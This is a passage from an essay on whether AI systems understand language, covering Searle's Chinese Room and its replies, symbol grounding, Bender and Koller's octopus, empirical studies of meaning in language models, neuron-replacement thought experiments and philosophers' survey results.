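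Searle first points out, correctly, that this reply gives up the claim he was attacking, since it admits that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols. He then argues that the additions don't help anyway. In the version that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he imagines the room inside the robot, with himself still in it. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the robot's arms, but nobody has told him so. In a variant, the camera's output arrives as binary digits on a ticker tape. The operator has more rules to follow but understands no more Chinese than before.

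Jerry Fodor replied in 1980 that Searle had tested only one causal connection between symbols and the world, which ran through a man sitting in the robot's head. Even if that connection is the wrong kind, Fodor argued, others might still give symbols meaning. He admitted that nobody knew which kind would.

This is logically correct, but it is hard to see what is wrong with the connection through the man. If he follows the rules reliably, a cup in front of the camera affects the robot's inner states and its arm much as it would if electronic circuits did his job, only far more slowly. By 1991 Fodor was arguing instead that a symbol must cause its effects directly, with nobody in between, so a man following the rules isn't running the program at all. Searle called this "perhaps the most desperate" of all the criticisms of his argument, and Fodor's requirement does look made up to exclude one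 example. Fodor would have done better to say that the robot's symbols are about cups whether or not the man knows it.

Searle had already tried to rebut that answer in his reply to Fodor's 1980 comment. He said that you can connect the symbol for egg foo yung to egg foo yung in any way you like, and the agent still won't know what the symbol means. To know that, the agent would have to be aware of the connection, and this awareness would already be a state with meaning, so the explanation would be circular.

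The argument assumes that a symbol has meaning only if someone in the system can interpret it, which causal theorists deny. On their theory, a toddler's word "milk" is about milk because of how milk led the toddler to use the word, and the toddler doesn't need a theory of reference. Searle can answer that the toddler also sees and tastes the milk. But then he is appealing to experience again, and the ticker-tape thought experiment adds nothing to that appeal.

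The operator's ignorance is also weak evidence about the robot's states, as it was about the system's. If Searle, unknowingly operating the robot, caused it to destroy part of Tokyo, nobody would charge him with the deaths. Tim Crane argues instead that an operator who had memorized the rules and went out among Chinese speakers would soon work out what the symbols meant. He surely would, but he would rely on his own eyes and understanding of restaurants, so this doesn't show that a computer that has neither could do the same.

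### A dictionary with no way out

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad turned the dispute into a problem for engineers by asking how the meaning of a system's symbols could be "intrinsic to the system" rather than "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". His main example is a Chinese dictionary that defines every word in Chinese. Someone who already speaks another language might just manage to learn Chinese from it, as codebreakers have deciphered ancient scripts, because they know what people tend to write about. Someone with no first language would look up symbols and find only more symbols to look up, without end. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière call this a symbolic "merry-go-round" in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023).

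Only some words need to be learned outside the dictionary. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?*, a 2008 paper that followed up Harnad's example, asks how many words a person would have to know already to learn the rest from definitions. A reader can learn any word whose definition uses only words they know, then use the new words to understand more definitions, until no more can be learned this way. Someone who knows "horse", "stripe" and "small", for example, can learn "zebra" and "pony". But if the dictionary defines "large" as "not small" and "small" as "not large", the reader has to learn one of the two some other way. A starting vocabulary is enough to learn the whole dictionary only if it includes at least one word from every such circle.

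Harnad proposed that a neural network learn the starting vocabulary by sorting sensory input into categories, such as horses and non-horses or stripes and non-stripes. A symbol system could then combine the names of these categories. A machine that had learned "horse" and "stripes", and read that a zebra is a striped horse, could recognize a zebra the first time it saw one. *The Vector Grounding Problem* notes that Harnad's target was therefore narrower than Searle's. Harnad was criticizing AI built from symbols alone and thought the problem solvable, while Searle's argument covers neural networks too. By 2012 Harnad was less hopeful, and held that even a robot with grounded symbols would lack the feeling of understanding.

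The textbook *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still presents the original problem, telling students that text, like other symbols, is ungrounded and that a word like "chair" doesn't get its meaning from other words alone. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) draws a more useful lesson from Searle. It accepts that adding sensors gives the operator "just more Chinese". But we knew from the start that the central symbol manipulator didn't understand, so the task is to explain how a system can understand given that its central part does not.

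### The octopus and the library

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known case that language models can't learn meaning from text alone. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to convey, which are usually about something outside language. Text contains only the expressions, they argue, so a system trained only on text has nothing from which to learn the relation.

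Their illustration involves two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and eventually learns to predict B's replies to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out, the octopus can get away with a vague compliment. But when a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice, the octopus can't invent anything useful because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

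Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and it produced nothing that would have helped. Any current chatbot would tell A to back away slowly and make herself look large, so the story's prediction about performance has failed. One reason is that the octopus has overheard only two people chatting, while a language model has processed many descriptions of bears. But good advice about bears doesn't refute Bender and Koller's main claim, which was that form alone can't provide meaning, however well a system performs.

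In 2023 Bender put the reader in the octopus's place. You are in the National Library of Thailand and know no Thai. You have unlimited time, but someone has removed every book with pictures or any text in another language. Bender asks whether you could learn what the Thai books mean. Most people look for a trick, such as finding a novel they know in translation and working from the plot. Bender argues that every such trick brings in something from outside the text.

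The library thought experiment is convincing about how a person would have to begin learning Thai, but it is less clear what information the books contain. People wrote them about a world in which rivers run downhill and orange is more like red than like blue, and these facts affect which words occur together. A cookbook, for instance, records what happened to real cakes. If the pattern of relations among Thai words is distinctive enough, only one assignment of words to things may fit it well. Experiments can test whether it is that distinctive. Meanwhile, philosophers have defended the models in three quite different ways.

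### Roles, communities and training

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), deny that meaning has to start with reference. Many words, such as "unicorn", refer to nothing, yet people understand them. They argue that human concepts get much of their meaning from their roles, and that language models probably capture an important part of those roles. It follows that we could settle whether a model's words have meaning only by examining the relations among its internal states, not by pointing out that it trained on text or that its goal was to predict the next token.

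The idea that symbols can have meaning without contact with the world is much more plausible for some words than for others. Understanding "mortgage" is mostly a matter of knowing how it relates to loans, houses and default, and text describes those relations in great detail. But someone who knew everything ever written about cinnamon, without ever tasting or smelling it, would still lack something that people ordinarily have in mind when they use the word.

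Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), start from the idea that reference depends on the world outside the speaker's mind. Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms, because he had learned it from a community in which some people could. Likewise, someone who has heard only one false thing about the mathematician Peano can still say something false about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen contrast this with ants whose tracks happen to spell out a sentence about him but refer to nobody. A language model's words are more like the misinformed speaker's, because their history leads back, through the training text, to people who knew Peano.

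This may well be right about reference, but it doesn't help much against Searle. By the same reasoning, the Chinese symbols that his operator hands out refer to hamburgers, since Chinese speakers established their use and wrote the rules. The words in a recording also refer to things in this way. But a word can inherit its reference from a community even if nothing that produces the word understands it. Searle argued that nothing in the room understood the answers, and he never denied that they were about hamburgers for the people who read them.

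Mollo and Millière come closer to what Searle's critics need, because they ask about a model's inner states and not just its words. They argue that a state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and was selected for carrying that information. Training does this kind of selection. When people rate a model's answers for accuracy, for example, training strengthens whatever states help the model get facts right. On this account, a model's states can be about the world even if it has no camera or body.

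A state that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 shows what this might look like. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that the state becomes active when a text in any of several languages mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, even indirectly, and when the input is a picture of it. The state reaches its highest levels only for that bridge. When the researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude what physical form it had, Claude said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. So the state both responds to the bridge and affects what the model says about it. Beckmann and Queloz add that if the state's function is to represent the bridge, its activation in an answer about Claude's body counts as an error, and a state that can be in error does more than correlate with the bridge.

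A sceptic can object that the initial training selected this state for predicting *words* about the bridge, so its function is to track the words. This is a good objection, but it applies to animals too. Frogs evolved a response to small dark moving things because those things were usually flies, and philosophers still dispute whether the frog represents flies or dark specks. If this uncertainty doesn't stop a frog's states from being about something, it shouldn't automatically stop a model's. The objection is also weaker for a model also trained on pictures, since the bridge's appearance as well as its name then helped shape the state.

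### What text carries about colour and space

Researchers can test how much of the world's structure text preserves by studying models trained only on text. Colour is a good test because researchers can identify the right structure without a theory of meaning. People judge orange to be close to red and far from blue, and researchers can represent these judgments as distances in a space.

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Mostafa Abdou and colleagues used data in which English speakers had named 330 colour chips. They compared the distances between the chips in a standard perceptual colour space with the distances between the colour words inside several text-only models. The two sets of distances matched significantly better than chance, and the match was closer for warm colours than for cool ones.

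Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether a model could use such a structure. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), they gave models a few examples that paired words with positions in a small grid, or colour names with the three numbers that screens use for red, green and blue. The largest version of GPT-3 could then often apply words missing from the examples, such as "right" after seeing "left". To check that it wasn't repeating pairings from its training text, they rotated the whole space, so that every word had a new value but kept its relations to the others. The model still did well, but it did much worse when they scrambled the pairings at random. This resembles Harnad's starting vocabulary, since a few words with values supplied from outside were enough to determine how others applied.

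In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark tested whether the Llama 2 models represent where places are. They gave a model the names of tens of thousands of places, recorded its internal vectors, and fitted a simple formula that turned each vector into a latitude and longitude. With the largest model, the formula accounted for about 91% of the variation in position among places around the world that they had left out of the fitting. Within New York City, it accounted for less than half. When they left out an entire country, the formula tended to put that country's places in roughly the right direction but the wrong position.

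The last result is the most informative for this dispute. A model could learn the locations of places from sentences that contain coordinates, and the researchers used real coordinates to fit the formula. The model's vectors seem to hold a good deal of information about where places lie relative to one another, but less about where a whole region belongs. That is roughly what one would expect if text conveyed the relations between things well but the things themselves poorly.

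A larger study by Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025), *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, supports the same conclusion. It compared language models' ratings of about 4,400 words with existing ratings from thousands of people. Both used the same scales, such as how pleasant a thing is, how strongly people experience it by smell, or how much they use their hands to deal with it. The models agreed best with people on properties that have little to do with the senses, less well on sensory properties, and least on those involving movement. Models also trained on images agreed better with people on visual properties in particular.

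This fits the contrast between mortgages and cinnamon. It is also evidence against the view that form conveys no meaning, since the text-only models didn't fail everywhere, and against the view that form conveys all of it, since images made a difference. But the study measures knowledge *about* experience, and a model can get better at rating how a rose smells without smelling anything. People blind from birth learn a great deal about colours from conversation, including which ones are similar. Few of us would say they don't know what "red" means, though they lack one way of telling which things are red.

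### Matching words to pictures without a key

If text and pictures reflect the same world, models trained on only one of them might arrange things similarly. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that they do, and that the similarity grows as the models improve. They took about a thousand captioned pictures, gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, and counted how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both. Better language models matched the vision models more closely. The highest score was about 0.16 out of 1, so fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched on average. Random arrangements would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement with a lot of noise or weak agreement.

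More recent experiments test directly whether relations alone can fix which words go with which things. In *It's a (Blind) Match!* (2025), Dominik Schnaus, Nikita Araslanov and Daniel Cremers tried to match categories of pictures to their names using only how similar the pictures were to each other and how similar the names were to each other. They searched for the pairing under which the two patterns of similarity agreed best. Ten categories allow 10! = 3,628,800 possible pairings. For many sets of categories, the search found a pairing far better than chance.

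This is close to Bender's library with a box of unlabelled photographs added. The photographs provide contact with the world, so the result doesn't show that anyone could learn Thai from the books alone. But it shows that the books contain more than Bender's story suggests, since the relations between their words can help to identify which photograph goes with which word. However, the problems were small, and the researchers developed a way to choose sets of categories whose patterns were distinctive enough to match. No one has matched a whole vocabulary to the visible world like this.

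The method has gone further between two text models. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues translated the vectors of one model into those of another without any matched examples, although the models had different designs and training data. In the best cases, the similarity between the translated vector and the correct one was 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. So the relations that models extract from text are not peculiar to one model's training. That alone doesn't connect them to anything outside text, because both models were trained on writing by people who see the same world.

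Two other experiments concern how much must be added to a text-only model to connect it to sight or sound. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (Sophie Wang, Phillip Isola and Brian Cheung, 2025) reports that telling a text-only model to imagine seeing a scene makes its internal states more like those of a vision model, and that telling it to imagine hearing makes them more like those of an audio model. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022), Jack Merullo and colleagues connected a vision model to a language model through a single linear layer and trained only that layer. The language model could then describe pictures. When the vision model had been trained without language, the descriptions conveyed properties such as an animal's size about as accurately as with other vision models, but they often confused categories such as hippos and elephants.

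Models trained only on text seem to need less help connecting words to the world than Bender and Koller's octopus example implied. With a fairly simple connection to a source of images, a model can apply many words that it learned entirely from text, which would be surprising if it had learned nothing about what those words apply to. Bender and Koller could reply that the added connection supplies the meaning. That is consistent with their definition, but it implies that most language learning happens before there is any meaning, which makes "no meaning" a rather misleading description of what the model had beforehand.

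### When the symbols come from a camera

Most of this argument concerned systems that take in and produce only text, but leading models no longer fit that description. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Large Language Models* that the term "large language model" now often covers models that process images and computer code as well as language. They define an agent as something that acts, observes the effects, and uses this feedback to adapt its actions.

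Tool use already weakens the comparison with the dictionary. A model that predicts what a program will print, runs it and receives an error message gets information that no earlier text contained. The error message is also text, but on a causal theory the form in which information arrives doesn't matter, just as it doesn't matter that a human pilot flying in cloud reads the altitude off a dial.

Robots are closer to the reply that Searle considered. In 2023, Google DeepMind described RT-2, a model trained on text and images from the web and then on recordings of a robot arm at work. It takes in a camera image and an instruction, and outputs a short string of whole numbers that set how far the arm moves or turns and whether the gripper closes. In about 6,000 trials, it succeeded 62% of the time in situations unlike those in the robot recordings, compared with 32% for an earlier model without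 the web training. It picked a rock when asked for something that could serve as a hammer.

In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested a similar model, π0.5, in kitchens and bedrooms it had never encountered, where it put away dishes and tidied up. Only a small part of its training data came from mobile robots doing household work. When the researchers left out the pictures and text from the web, the robot got worse at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of object, so that data had helped it find the right thing in an actual room.

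On a causal theory, this meets the requirement of the robot reply. The robot's state for a cup responds to cups through the camera and guides its arm toward them. It acquired this role through learning, so it would also meet Dretske's condition. Researchers can test each part, for instance by changing the state and seeing whether the arm reaches for something else. Bender and Koller's argument would also be hard to apply to the word "cup" in such a system, since they allow that training data beyond text can provide meaning. That concession doesn't automatically cover the rest of the vocabulary, because the robot has handled cups but knows of Julius Caesar only from text. Historians also know of him only from text, but they can connect it to a lifetime of dealing with other people.

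For Searle, none of this changes anything, because he could sit inside RT-2, receive the camera image as numbers, do the arithmetic, and hand out numbers that moved an arm he knew nothing about. The Canadian philosopher Paul Thagard has said that self-driving cars refuted the Chinese Room, but in 1980 Searle had already described a robot that perceives and moves about, and denied that it had any intentional states. He said that if nobody could tell a robot's behaviour from a person's, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to attribute intentionality to it, but that once we found out it ran on a formal program, we would regard it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy".

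Better robots therefore can't change his verdict, and neither can finding states inside them that track cups, because he would count those states as part of the program. Only a discovery about the hardware could change it. If scientists worked out which physical powers of the brain produce conscious understanding, and then found the same powers in a robot's chips, he would have to accept that the robot understands.

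## Whether a simulated brain would think, and what intuition proves

Nobody knows which physical powers of the brain produce understanding. According to the brain simulator reply, a machine could understand even if nobody identified those powers, because its program could copy everything the neurons do. The program would simulate every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker answering questions about a story, rather than store facts about restaurants. Supporters of the reply argue that anyone who denies that the machine understands the story must also deny that the speaker does.

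Searle calls the brain simulator reply odd for a believer in strong AI, because the theory's appeal was that the mind relates to the brain as a program relates to hardware, so people could study the mind without knowing how brains work. That is a fair complaint about a research programme, but it doesn't answer the reply. Searle claims that no program is enough for understanding, so a single program that was enough would refute him, even if it was copied from a brain.

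### The water pipes

Searle's main answer is another thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese operates a set of water pipes. When Chinese symbols arrive, he looks up in an English rulebook which valves to open and close. Each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse, a junction between neurons, in a Chinese speaker's brain. After he has opened the right valves, the answer comes out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that it would be absurd to claim that the two together do. In his view, the simulation copies only the "formal shadow" of the brain's activity and leaves out its power to cause mental states.

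In the original room, Searle could report that he had done everything the program required and still understood nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he can't rely on this in the water-pipe version, because the man is only helping the plumbing to work and nobody expected him to understand. Searle's argument then rests on the intuition that plumbing doesn't think. He adds that the man could memorize the pipes and imagine all the firings, but this only revives the dispute over whether a second mind could exist in a man who has memorized a rulebook.

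The intuition about plumbing is the same as Leibniz's about his mill, and it is wrong about the brain, the one case we can check. A visitor walking through a hugely enlarged brain would see chemicals squirting across gaps and nothing that looked like understanding. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that Searle's reasoning would prove that brains can't understand, since concentrations of neurotransmitters are meaningless in themselves. Searle can reply that we know from our own case that brains produce minds, but we don't know this about pipes. He is right, so the comparison gives no reason to think that the pipes understand. But our failure to see how a mechanism could understand is very weak evidence that it doesn't.

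"Shadow" is also a poor description of working pipes. Suppose engineers replaced the man with valves that opened when enough water pressed on them, much as a neuron fires when its combined inputs are strong enough. The flow in one pipe would then cause the flow in the next, in the same pattern as in the brain. The system would still differ from a brain in its material and in whatever neurons do besides firing. Either difference might matter, but Searle's story gives no reason to think so beyond the original intuition.

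### Replacing neurons one at a time

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn answered Searle in 1980 with a case that produces the opposite intuition. In it, surgeons gradually replace your brain cells with chips, each of which responds to every input with the same output as the cell it replaces. If Searle is right, Pylyshyn wrote, you would probably keep speaking exactly as you do now, "except that you would eventually stop meaning anything by it".

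The Stanford Encyclopedia connects this case to the Chinese Room through a scenario in which a man named Otto has a disease that destroys his neurons. When the first one fails, surgeons install an artificial neuron, or "synron", beside it. Whenever neighbouring neurons stimulate the synron, a light goes on in a distant room, where Searle works switches according to a program. A radio signal then makes the synron release real neurotransmitters. Neither man knows about the other. The synron behaves just as the lost neuron did, so the rest of Otto's brain works as before. As the disease spreads, Searle takes over more and more neurons.

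Suppose he eventually controls all of them and works fast enough to keep up. He is then running a brain simulator connected to a living body. Otto still chats with his family and says he understands them. Anyone who thinks a brain simulator understands nothing has to explain when Otto stopped understanding.

| What happens to Otto's understanding | What follows |
| --- | --- |
| It vanishes when one particular neuron is replaced | One cell among roughly 86 billion makes all the difference, although nothing else in the brain changes |
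| It fades gradually | Halfway through, Otto only half understands his own words but sincerely insists that he understands them perfectly |
| It survives | A brain made entirely of synrons, controlled by a program, understands |

Hardly anyone would defend the sudden loss. David Cole and Robert Foelber explored cases like this in 1984, and David Chalmers used them in 1996 to argue about conscious experience. If experience faded, Chalmers says, someone halfway through the process might look at a bright red jersey, experience only a pale pink, and describe it as bright red. He would be rational and attentive but wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing. Chalmers also imagines a switch that transfers part of someone's brain activity between neurons and a silicon duplicate. If the two produced different experiences, the colours the person saw would change each time the switch moved,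 but he would never notice, because the rest of his brain would be doing the same thing either way.

Searle didn't discuss neuron replacement in his 1980 paper, but he allowed that something other than neurons might have the powers a mind needs. He could therefore accept that Otto still understands, provided he attributed the understanding to the synrons' physical powers and not to the program. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he considered replacing a patient's neurons with silicon chips and described three possible outcomes. The patient's mental life might continue unchanged. It might shrink while his behaviour stayed the same, so that he found himself going blind and heard his own voice, outside his control, reporting a red object. Or his mind might survive while his body became paralysed.

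Paralysis isn't a possible result of the experiment as Pylyshyn described it, because it would mean that the chips weren't producing the right outputs. Chalmers points out a problem with the shrinking mind. The patient is horrified to discover that he is going blind, but every remaining neuron fires exactly as it would if he could see, so his horror corresponds to no change in their activity. That is awkward for Searle, who believes that brain processes cause all our mental states. He could say instead that the patient's mind fades without his noticing, but then he has to accept the consequences that Chalmers finds implausible.

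Gradual replacement doesn't refute Searle. Many small changes can add up to a large one, as when an adding device works in larger and larger blocks until it is only a lookup table. The comparison is inexact, because the adding device's processing changes along the way, while Otto's stays the same, at least at the level of neurons firing. Searle can consistently say that understanding causes Otto to speak sensibly before the operations and that something else produces the same words afterwards. But on that view, if surgeons had replaced Searle's own neurons overnight, he would have woken up just as sure that he understood English, and he would have been wrong. This weakens the Chinese Room argument, which depends on our trusting that kind of certainty.

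A better response is to question whether such a replacement is possible. Besides firing, neurons respond to hormones, grow new connections, and exchange chemicals with other kinds of cells. If a device copied only the firing, Otto's brain would soon behave differently. A device that copied everything might have to be so much like a living cell that we could no longer learn anything about silicon from the experiment. Biologists would have to settle this, because we can't tell by intuition how much of a cell's chemistry affects its neighbours.

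### The luminous room

Many people feel both that the pipes understand nothing and that Otto understands as well as ever. But the pipes and Otto's synrons could be organized the same way at the level of neurons. Unless understanding depends on the material or on Otto's contact with the world, one of these intuitions is wrong. Thagard proposes that every thought experiment in philosophy has an equal and opposite one, and these two seem to fit his proposal.

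Paul and Patricia Churchland use an example from physics to explain how Searle's intuition could mislead us. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The Churchlands imagine a critic who waves a magnet in a dark room. According to Maxwell, this produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark, so the critic concludes that such waves are not enough for light. His argument is modelled on Searle's and includes the premise that forces are not sufficient for luminance.

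The critic overlooks frequency. Waving a magnet three times a second produces waves 100,000 kilometres long, but our eyes can't detect them because visible light oscillates about 500 trillion times a second. Similarly, the Churchlands argue that not noticing any understanding in the room is a poor reason to deny that symbol manipulation could ever produce it.

The Churchlands agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but they think this is because it uses the wrong kind of computation. They object to his confidence that he can rule out every kind of computation by imagining one.

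Searle replied that the comparison fails because light has a physical explanation, whereas formal symbols have no physical powers that could explain anything. This isn't convincing, since a running computer is as physical as a magnet. A better objection is that Maxwell had strong evidence for his theory despite the dark room. He had calculated the speed of electromagnetic waves from electrical measurements and found that it matched the speed of light. No theory of computation has had comparable success in explaining understanding, so the luminous room shows only that the intuition could be wrong.

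### Whether speed matters

The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker thinks the crucial similarity between the two rooms is slowness. Searle slows mental computation until we no longer think of it as understanding, just as the critic slows electromagnetic waves until we no longer see them as light.

The water pipes are an extreme case. A human brain has very roughly 10^14 synapses. If each is active about once a second, a man who operates one valve a second needs about three million years to simulate one second of thought. An hour's conversation would take him 11 billion years, which is longer than the Sun will last. When we picture the man turning a few taps and feel sure that nothing understands Chinese, we are picturing almost none of the process.

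Daniel Dennett draws a stronger conclusion, that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence. A creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to protect itself is not practically intelligent, however complex it is. The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagrees, arguing that even an extremely slow system could meet every necessary condition for thinking or consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that Searle's claim was about understanding rather than intelligence. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

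Maudlin seems right that understanding doesn't depend on speed. Slowing a light wave changes its frequency, which determines whether we can see it, but slowing a computation leaves every step and the result the same. If the pipes and the person questioning them slowed down together, the person wouldn't notice any change. Dennett is right that one useful kind of intelligence requires speed, but how much it requires depends on the surroundings. A slow thinker might be helpless in traffic but excellent at chess by post. Speed also helps to explain why we shouldn't trust our intuition about the pipes.

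### When a theory may overrule an intuition

Ned Block objected in 1980 that Searle's argument relies on intuitions that certain things don't think, and that a good theory can sometimes overrule such intuitions. We might discover that people and some computer-controlled robots belong to the same natural kind, as a chemist might discover that two substances that look very different are the same. It would then be reasonable to change our concept of understanding to fit.

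Searle insists that some cases are clear whatever theory we hold. He says his car and adding machine understand nothing, because "they are not in that line of business". When people say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, he thinks they are speaking metaphorically and extending their own purposes to their tools. He puts a programmed computer in the same group and says its understanding is zero.

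The car is a clear case of something that doesn't understand, partly because we can explain everything it does without assuming that it understands. A system that can discuss any story in Chinese is different, and calling it another clear case assumes what Searle set out to prove. People have also been wrong about cases that seemed just as clear, as when they thought whales were obviously fish.

But biologists reclassified whales because they had found that whales have lungs and warm blood and suckle their young, as land mammals do, not merely because intuitions can be wrong. Jerome Wakefield, who develops Block's objection, says that we should likewise accept a computational theory of meaning for what it explains, not for how well it fits our intuitions. Such a theory would have to explain facts that both sides accept, such as why someone understands one sentence and not another, before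 we could use it to judge the case of the pipes. Wakefield doubts that computational theories can do this, because he thinks they leave meanings indeterminate.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the whole debate inconclusive. Searle's supporters find his conclusion so obvious that they see objections as attempts to save strong AI by any means, while Douglas Hofstadter called the argument a "religious diatribe against AI, masquerading as a serious scientific argument".

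### What philosophers believe

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, surveyed philosophers in October and November 2020. It invited about 7,700 people, most of them in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed the survey. One question was "Chinese room: understands or doesn't understand?" According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 67% of the 1,031 people who answered accepted or leaned toward "doesn't understand", 18% chose "understands", and 15% gave some other answer. Another 122 skipped the question or said they didn't know enough about it.

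| Question | Answers | Number answering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese room | Understands 18%, doesn't understand 67% | 1,031 |
| Replacing a brain with a digital emulation | Survival 27%, death 54% | 1,016 |
| Teletransporter that rebuilds you from new matter | Survival 35%, death 40% | 1,575 |
| Are some current AI systems conscious? | Yes 3%, no 82% | 1,092 |
| Will some future AI systems be conscious? | Yes 39%, no 27% | 1,092 |

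The first row is good evidence that many philosophers share Searle's intuition, but not that they accept his argument. The question doesn't specify who or what would do the understanding, so someone who thinks the whole system might understand even though the man doesn't could choose either answer. The Churchlands would presumably have answered "doesn't understand", even though they thought the argument was mistaken. When asked what makes a mental state be about something, only 13% of respondents favoured conscious experience, the answer closest to Searle's own view, while 35% favoured causes or biological function.

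The survey's question about emulation comes closest to the case of a simulated brain, but it concerns whether you would survive, not whether the emulation would think. Someone might expect the emulation to be a thinking copy and still count the procedure as your death. The teletransporter produces a copy made of ordinary flesh, and 40% called that death too. Much of the pessimism about emulation may therefore come from doubt that anyone survives being copied, rather than doubt that a computer could think.

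The sample was also partly self-selected. The survey assigned the Chinese Room question to only about 300 of the people who finished it, and the others who answered it had volunteered for extra questions. They answered two years before ChatGPT appeared, although Searle would say this makes no difference. A count of opinions can't settle the matter. It is useful evidence when people judge independently and have some way of getting the answer right, but philosophers learn about the room from the same few papers, and the critics dispute whether intuition about it is reliable.

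Two later surveys asked about subjective experience rather than understanding. Caviola and Saad (2025) questioned 67 experts in fields including AI, philosophy and forecasting. The median expert gave a 90% probability that computers capable of subjective experience are possible in principle, and a 65% probability that someone will create one by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample may be skewed, and people who already take digital minds seriously seem more likely to answer such a survey. *AI and Consciousness*, a 2026 book draft by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, cites a survey of 582 AI researchers in which the median respondent gave a 25% probability that such a computer will exist within ten years and a 70% probability that one will exist by 2100. These numbers don't conflict with the 67%, because someone can believe that a computer will one day be conscious and also that the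 Chinese Room understands nothing.

### Meat machines

Pinker mentions a science fiction story in which aliens can't believe that humans think, because our heads are full of meat. Several researchers now argue that what brains are made of may matter. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth asks whether AI could be "not only intelligent, but also conscious". He argues that consciousness probably depends on our being living organisms and that computation may not be enough for it, but he doesn't deny that AI can be intelligent.

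Block asks in the title of a recent paper whether only "meat machines" can be conscious. In the brain, biological mechanisms play the computational roles that functionalists care about. According to *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a summary of the paper, Block thinks the functionalism behind many theories of consciousness neglects the possibility that consciousness requires the mechanisms themselves. He discussed the paper in January 2026 on physicist Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape.

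This fits his earlier view that intelligence depends on how a system processes information. He can consistently hold that a simulated brain would be intelligent, because it processes information in the right way, but doubt that it would be conscious, because it lacks the right biology.

One objection is that the mechanisms beneath a computation may be further computations, which a more detailed program could copy. Block replies that these levels eventually end in something that isn't computational. That is plausible, but it is equally true of a computer, whose logic gates depend on the physics of electrons in silicon. Block still needs a reason to think that the physics of neurons produces experience and the physics of chips doesn't. The best available reason is that every creature we are confident is conscious has neurons. But these creatures all evolved from common ancestors, so they would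 probably share many features that have nothing to do with consciousness.

People who think AI could be conscious often cite a 2023 report by philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers, which found "no obvious technological barriers" to conscious AI under a wide range of scientific theories. Block objects that those theories ignore biology, so the report won't persuade him.

In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel separates two claims that defenders of biology sometimes confuse. He reads the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith as claiming that biology makes possible abilities that ordinary computers could never match in practice, perhaps because of metabolism or quantum effects inside cells. He reads Searle as claiming that a computer might do everything a conscious animal does and still have no experience. He thinks Block explores both claims.

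Only the claim about abilities counts against machine intelligence, and people can test it. Schwitzgebel considers it speculative but can't rule it out. Computers have already matched or beaten people at a great deal of mathematics and physics, so biology probably isn't essential to that kind of reasoning. It might still be essential to what a dog does when it chases a rabbit through a wood. Nothing a machine does could count against the claim about experience. That claim also has the difficulty Otto raised, since a person whose experience had disappeared would go on describing it.

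Even if functionalists are right that a simulated brain would think, that gives little support to the claim that language models understand. Otto's synrons preserve the organization of a brain that everyone agrees could understand. A language model isn't made by replacing a person's neurons, and its layers don't copy the connections of any brain. To argue that a model understands, a functionalist needs a less detailed description of what brains do when they understand, and evidence that the trained model does the same.

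## What has been found inside large language models

A trained model is easier to study than a brain in one respect, because researchers can record every number it computes, change any of them, and run the same prompt again. But the numbers are unlabeled, and each layer produces thousands of them for every token. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work out which of these numbers represent something and how the model uses them.

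### Finding a representation and changing it

The simplest tool is a probe. Suppose researchers want to know whether a network that reads the moves of a board game represents a certain square as occupied. They run it on thousands of games, record the vector x that one layer produces each time, and note whether the square really was occupied. They then fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that

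w · x + b

is positive when the square is occupied and negative when it is empty. If the formula also works on games they didn't use to fit it, the layer contains the information. The formula that recovered latitudes and longitudes from Llama 2's vectors was a probe of this kind.

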